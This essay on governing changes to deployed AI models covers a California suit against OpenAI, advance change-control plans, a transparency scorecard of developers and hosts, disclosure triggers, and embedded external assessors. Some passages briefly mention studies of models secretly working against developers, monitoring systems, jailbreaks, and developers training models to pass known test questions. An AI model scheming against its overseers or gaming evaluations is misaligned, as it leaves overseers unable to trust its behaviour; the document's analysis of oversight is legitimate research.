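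OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*). He said the company takes misalignment seriously and will keep working with the attorney general. He also pointed to OpenAI's technical report, an independent report it commissioned, and its stronger safeguards (The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) gives the fuller statement). Before the suit, OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

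OpenAI's reply is relevant to whether the state is treating it fairly, but it doesn't answer the allegation about misleading statements. A company that falsely claims to monitor its tests constantly can't use its competitors' failures as a defence. The state still has to prove that OpenAI's statements were misleading when the company made them, and the later discovery of a flaw wouldn't be enough.

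The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The count could be much higher if the court counted each misleading statement separately. Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. Those orders could cost the company far more than the penalties.

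Older laws like these can also apply to a released product, regardless of how much computing the developer used or whether it considers the model substantially modified. A developer that advertises a filter and then quietly weakens it could face a claim that it misled customers, even if SB 53 doesn't require a new report. At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over harm they attribute to its chatbot, Scripps News reports. British Columbia has sued over a school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to the Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

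General laws are a poor guide for someone planning a change because they don't list the events that trigger a duty or set filing deadlines, and a court decides only afterwards whether the company behaved acceptably. Companies should therefore keep public descriptions of their safeguards accurate. A product team that removes or weakens a protection should search the company's website for claims about it on the same day.

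### Approving a plan of changes in advance

Unlike the EU Code and SB 53, US medical-device regulation allows a manufacturer to have a series of future changes cleared in advance. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approach, which is built around a "predetermined change control plan". The manufacturer of a machine-learning device specifies the changes it expects to make and the methods it will use to make and check them. It also monitors how the device performs in real use. If the FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

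For software that detects broken wrists in X-rays, the plan might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from new hospitals, provided it still finds at least 95% of the fractures in a fixed set of test images and raises no more false alarms than before. The manufacturer would have to submit a new application to make the software detect tumours as well.

The AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as some medical software. A provider needs a new assessment if it changes the system's purpose, or if it makes a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance. But these rules are separate from those for general-purpose models, so a chatbot developer can't simply rely on them.

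Parts of the approach would work well for language models. A plan could let staff adjust a classifier's threshold at any time, as long as the classifier still catches 95% of a fixed set of harmful replies and wrongly blocks no more than 2% of legitimate biology questions. It could also let them add sites that don't accept uploads to an allowlist. Staff could then correct a fault within hours and still know which tests they had to run. They would also have chosen the limits before an incident, when nobody was pressing them to accept a bad result.

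The Code already contains some of what such a plan needs. In the model report, a developer describes how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, how future versions may differ, what new safeguards it plans, and the conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. The Code does not provide for test limits for each planned change, or for an agreement with the AI Office that changes within those limits need no further update.

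That agreement would be hard to get, because nobody has the FDA's role for language models. The FDA decides whether a device of this kind can go on sale, while the EU and California receive reports about language models but don't approve them before release. The AI Office could comment on a plan, and a company would be wise to listen, but a comment is much weaker than an authorisation. A regulator with the power to approve plans would also need enough staff to read them.

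Language models are also harder to test than a device with one job, such as detecting wrist fractures, where each result is either right or wrong. People who want to misuse a chatbot change their methods, so a fixed set of harmful requests becomes less useful over time. A fixed test also can't cover every conversation, as the flattery in GPT-4o showed.

A plan therefore suits small, repeated corrections, such as raising a filter's threshold, much better than new abilities. It shouldn't cover connecting a chatbot to the internet, for example, and explicitly excluding such changes would at least remove the doubt about whether they need a new assessment.

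Approving a change in advance also doesn't help users who don't know it has happened. Ferrario and Hatherley use the term "update opacity" for when people can't tell why a system now gives a different answer to the same input. A doctor who has learned when to trust a device's warnings may misjudge them after the manufacturer retrains it, even if the change was within the rules. Announcing every update would overwhelm people, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose telling users only when a change passes a threshold, which would differ by type of user. For example, a programmer using a chatbot would need to know that a new filter blocks more debugging requests, but most other customers would not.

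## What outsiders can check

A notice about a new filter is useful only if people have some reason to believe it. Researchers, customers and journalists can send questions to a model and read what its developer has published, but they usually can't confirm that the published safety results came from the system they are using.

### Matching an answer to a test

Suppose a school wants to give its pupils a chatbot, and the developer's system card reports that the model responded well in 95% of test conversations about self-harm. To rely on that figure, the school has to know which version of the model its pupils will use, whether the developer tested that version, and which content policy (the rules on acceptable use) applied to it. If the school can't find out the version, the figure may be for a model its pupils never use. Abraham and Bucknall call the link between the test result, the version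 and the policy a chain of custody, the term police use for the record of who has handled a piece of evidence.

Outsiders often can't link a developer's test results and policies to a specific model, because the developer keeps the same name while changing what it refers to. Many developers offer aliases, which are names they can point to a newer snapshot at any time. DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. A dated name is supposed to refer to one snapshot permanently, but it doesn't help much if the developer uses a different name in its test report. OpenAI sells access to a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07, but its GPT-5 system card gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" without matching either to a dated snapshot. OpenAI's usage policies cover the whole service, so an auditor also can't tell which revision of them applied to the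 tested model.

ChatGPT users know even less than programmers do. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 and published safety scores for the new version 24 days later. In the meantime, anyone who looked up GPT-5's safety results found those of the August model.

The same model can also behave differently, or stay available longer, depending on which company runs it. Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API in April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it for another 143 days. A researcher who tests a model through one company therefore can't assume the results hold for customers of another.

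Even an exact match between snapshots doesn't cover the prompts, filters and tools around the model. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* calls for evaluation reports to disclose the system tested, its tool access and the methods used to draw out its capabilities. If developers applied this standard to their own system cards, the school would at least know what the developer had tested.

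### What the scorecard found

Abraham and Bucknall examined nine developers that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also examined seven hosts, which run models for customers, often models developed by other companies. They assessed each developer on 29 questions about subjects such as version names, change notices and safety tests, and each host on four separate questions.

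One rater scored all the companies, using public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the companies again, so it is unclear how often a second rater would have disagreed.

The developers scored an average of 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8, though Meta's API was open only to some customers for part of the study. In any case, I don't think readers can conclude much from the totals.

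A developer can earn up to nine points on three questions about notice periods and how long models stay available, but only one for letting outsiders match an answer to an evaluation, so the individual results are more useful than the total score.

| What the developer does | Developers |
|---|---|
| Uses versioned or dated model names | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents new safety tests for major releases | 6 of 9 |
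| Documents a snapshot name that will not change | 5 of 9 |
| Documents changes in how existing models behave | 3 or 4 of 9 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its release notes | 2 of 9 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias refers to | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot it tested | 1 of 9, in part |
| Lets an outsider match an answer to an evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| Ties its content policy to a model version | 0 of 9 |

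The figure is uncertain because the paper has "four of nine" in the text but 3/9 in the score beside it. The error doesn't affect the main argument, but it concerns the question most relevant to corrections after release.

Anthropic partly meets the test for naming the snapshot. It uses fixed identifiers and states that it evaluated the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7. However, some of its results for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Reporting the highest score is a sensible way to look for the worst a model could do, but it means some of the numbers don't describe the released model.

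The two zeros are probably the most reliable results, because Abraham and Bucknall searched the documentation again for a counterexample whenever every developer scored zero on a question. They also reject the explanation that developers don't test seriously, since most developers publish detailed results. Customers can read these but cannot confirm that the results apply to the model they are using.

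### What public evidence cannot show

A developer could keep perfect internal records linking every answer to a tested snapshot and still score zero because it publishes none of them, so a low score isn't evidence of misconduct. A developer could also score well with a tidy public changelog that leaves out an important change. The rater had no access to weights, routing or private system prompts, so could not have detected the omission.

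Outsiders can learn more by sending a model the same questions at regular intervals. For example, Anthropic's retrained classifier raised the false alarm rate on advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Someone who sent 200 such questions before and after the change would have seen about 36 blocked the first time and 43 the second. If the 43 included all of the first 36, that would be good evidence of a change. The tester still couldn't tell whether the developer had changed a classifier, the system prompt, the routing or the model itself.

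This kind of testing may also break a developer's terms of service. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine developers as restricting benchmarking (measuring a model's performance on a set of tests). Cohere prohibits it explicitly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader rules against using their services to compete with them, and a lawyer could argue that the rules cover benchmarking.

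Counting all six together makes the restrictions look more uniform than they are, because a university that measures false refusals isn't building a rival product. The broader rules can still discourage a small research group that can't afford legal advice. Anthropic used such a rule to cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025, and news reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. But OpenAI is a direct competitor, so it's hard to infer from this case how Anthropic would treat academics.

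Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. Testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. Requiring this notice after the test would be better than requiring it before, because a provider that could identify the tester's account could treat it differently.

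### Tying a test to the files

Replicate, one of the hosts, already identifies each version of a model by a content hash, a short string calculated from the version's files. Any change to the files produces a different hash. An evaluator can record the hash during a test and check months later whether Replicate is still running the same version. Replicate also keeps older versions available.

Abraham and Bucknall conclude that the missing connection is technically possible but that most providers don't offer it. Providers could probably also disclose more about how they run models. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI published the numerical precision at which it runs each model, which can affect the model's answers.

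The Replicate example is good evidence that a company can keep and publish such records. It is weaker evidence that outsiders could verify a closed model, because they don't have the files and would see only a hash that the developer reports. They would have to trust that the developer's servers were running the files that match the hash. A hash would still be better than a loose product name, because a developer that changed the model and kept reporting the old hash would be making a plainly false statement.

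The developer would also need hashes for the system prompt and each classifier. These would show that a component had changed without revealing its contents. Because routing can send two customers to different models, each answer would have to come with the hashes of the components that produced it.

### When a change should trigger disclosure

The laws on substantial or material changes leave developers a lot of room for judgement. Abraham and Bucknall propose three more specific triggers:

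- **Capability:** a change moves benchmark scores beyond a set limit, significantly alters refusals on a fixed safety test, or introduces a dangerous new capability. The developer then has to repeat the full evaluation.
- **Drift:** the model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move too far from its earlier answers, even though its name is the same. The developer has to update its documentation.
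- **Component:** the developer changes something around the model, such as a classifier, a tool, the routing or the system prompt. It has to disclose the change within a fixed period.

Anthropic's retrained classifier shows how these would work. It clearly meets the component trigger, so Anthropic would have to log the change.

Whether the change meets the drift trigger depends on the test prompts. If 1% of them were advanced biology questions, the extra false alarms would raise the overall refusal rate by about 0.04 percentage points, which is probably too small for the test to detect. If most of them were biology questions, the test would easily detect the change.

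Read literally, the capability trigger would require Anthropic to repeat its full evaluation because it had made the product safer. The new classifier stopped most of the later attacks that would have got past the old one, which is surely a significant change in refusals if blocked requests count as refusals. A better rule would require a full evaluation only when the system starts to comply with harmful requests more often. If false refusals increase, a short test on legitimate users' questions would be enough.

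### Objections to the triggers

A developer that knows the test questions can train its model to do well on them while its behaviour changes elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall accept this and suggest changing the questions regularly or giving qualified outsiders a secret set. Both are practical. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), MLCommons keeps reserve prompts for its AILuminate benchmark so that it can rotate them, and Google DeepMind researchers have described a test in which Google can't see the evaluator's prompts. However, other researchers can't check whether secret questions are fair.

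The thresholds are also somewhat arbitrary. If a 5% change triggers a new evaluation, a developer has good reason to stop at 4.9%. Abraham and Bucknall describe their thresholds as illustrative and admit that choosing them involves value judgements. But a company that decides for itself what counts as "material" also uses a threshold, and outsiders can't see it. A public threshold that people can criticise is better, even if the first one turns out to be wrong.

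Disclosure may also help attackers, depending on how much the developer reveals. An attacker learns very little from a notice that a biology classifier changed on 12 March, and could probably find that out by trying a few old jailbreaks. A description of the attack that the new classifier blocks would be much more useful, especially if older models without the classifier are still on sale. The developer can publish the date immediately and withhold the details until it has protected those models.

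Disclosure doesn't have to delay an urgent fix. The component trigger sets a period for reporting a change, so staff could install a filter at night and log it the next morning. The capability trigger would need an emergency exception, because a full evaluation takes much longer.

### What users can know about a changed system

A developer that logged every component change might produce hundreds of entries a year, and few customers would read them. Ferrario and Hatherley warn against this kind of overload, but they also reject stopping updates altogether, because a system that never changes gradually becomes less suited to its work.

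They describe three ways in which users can fail to understand a change. The developer may not have kept a usable record of it. The record may exist but be out of the user's reach, as when it is in technical documents that a doctor has no time to read during an emergency. Or users may read the information and still not know what to do with it. For example, a programmer who reads "we improved our safety classifiers" can't tell that the product will now block more of his debugging requests.

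The scorecard mostly measures whether information exists and whether outsiders can get it, so a developer could score full marks and still leave its users confused. The developer could probably solve this by keeping a complete log for auditors and regulators and writing short notices for the people a change affects. It would choose what went into the notices, but outsiders could compare them with the log and object if something important was missing.

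Ferrario and Hatherley write mainly about systems such as medical software. A chatbot normally chooses its words partly at random, so it can give two different answers to the same question on the same day without any update, and a user can learn very little from a single changed answer. Notices about chatbots should therefore give rates, such as the share of advanced biology questions that a filter blocked before and after a change.

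They also mention update compatibility, which means limiting updates so that behaviour stays the same where users depend on it. A developer could apply this to a coding model by keeping a set of ordinary customer requests and checking that a new filter still allows them. Users would then not need to learn about the change, at least for the requests in the set.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Outsiders who work inside a company can check things that no public document would reveal. OpenAI has had outside groups test its models before release. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI reported that it gave assessors of its o3 model early checkpoints (versions saved during training) and the final launch candidates.

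The evaluation company Apollo Research thought this kind of access was too limited. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), it argued that severe risks can arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and that these risks depend on the company's procedures as well as the model. It wanted evaluators to have the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" that September.

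OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms below come mostly from that announcement, which thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will study | What it may see | Changes after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Not among its questions |
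| **METR** | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints and transcripts, and monitoring records, from that run | Not in this study; the scope of a second one, on monitoring, is not settled |
| **Transluce** | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, including their raw reasoning, and selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Only indirectly, if OpenAI uses the same tests on later updates |
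| **Goodfire** | The internal workings of models, to help find and correct faults in training | Internal models and systems, in unspecified detail | Not mentioned |

OpenAI says that these first assessments focus on training and internal use, which is understandable after the Hugging Face break-in, since that involved unreleased models. But none of the four is tasked with checking whether the system customers use is still the one OpenAI tested. A follow-up study by Transluce, planned for early 2027, would look at how test results affect release decisions, but it would not cover a browser or a filter that OpenAI added afterwards.

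The assessors can publish their findings, with restrictions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work within OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined.

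Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions of its six-week study. Transluce accepts no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. It can ask for more access, and it will publish which requests OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report.

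### Whether the access is too narrow

Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve the members of the research teams and choose which staff they may speak to. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the assessors' own announcements support much of the criticism.

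Controlling which employees outside assessors can talk to is more serious than screening the assessors before they see company secrets, which is ordinary security practice, because the employee who knows about a problem may not be on the approved list. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, if someone outside that list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees.

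According to thezvi, OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately while working with outsiders. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside team investigating the Hugging Face break-in. He now accuses the company of quietly abandoning Altman's promise. Whatever the reasons for them, the firings may make other employees more cautious about what they tell an assessor.

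OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The point about the lack of standards is only partly convincing. Transluce will document its conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and MINT Lab reports that AVERI, led by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has defined four levels of assurance for AI audits. OpenAI could have used these to explain how much access it was granting, though neither is an established industry rule. The lack of standards also doesn't explain why the terms fall short of what Altman promised.

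Still, the programme is a real improvement on what came before. The three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site, or at most 18 working days between them, and relied heavily on AI agents to read the material. Apollo's team alone will have roughly 500 working days. That is enough to test OpenAI's claims about a few models properly, provided the company doesn't withhold the most important evidence.

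### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic pledged employee-level access for embedded evaluators before OpenAI did. METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report does not test that pledge, because Anthropic engaged METR before announcing the new terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that the review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

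On paper, Anthropic's veto was a stronger control over publication than OpenAI's right to request redactions from Apollo. The reviewers also saw much less than Apollo will. METR expects different terms in future. A fair comparison of the two programmes will depend on what Anthropic's embedded evaluators get to see, and on whether either company lets its evaluators examine changes to released products.

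On a few randomly chosen dates, an assessor with access to the servers could hash the weights, system prompt and classifiers in use and compare the hashes with the developer's test records. The assessor could then publish whether they matched without revealing the contents. This would require much less access than a study of whether models secretly work against their developers, and it would give customers evidence linking the system they use to the one that was tested, which none of the nine developers currently provides.
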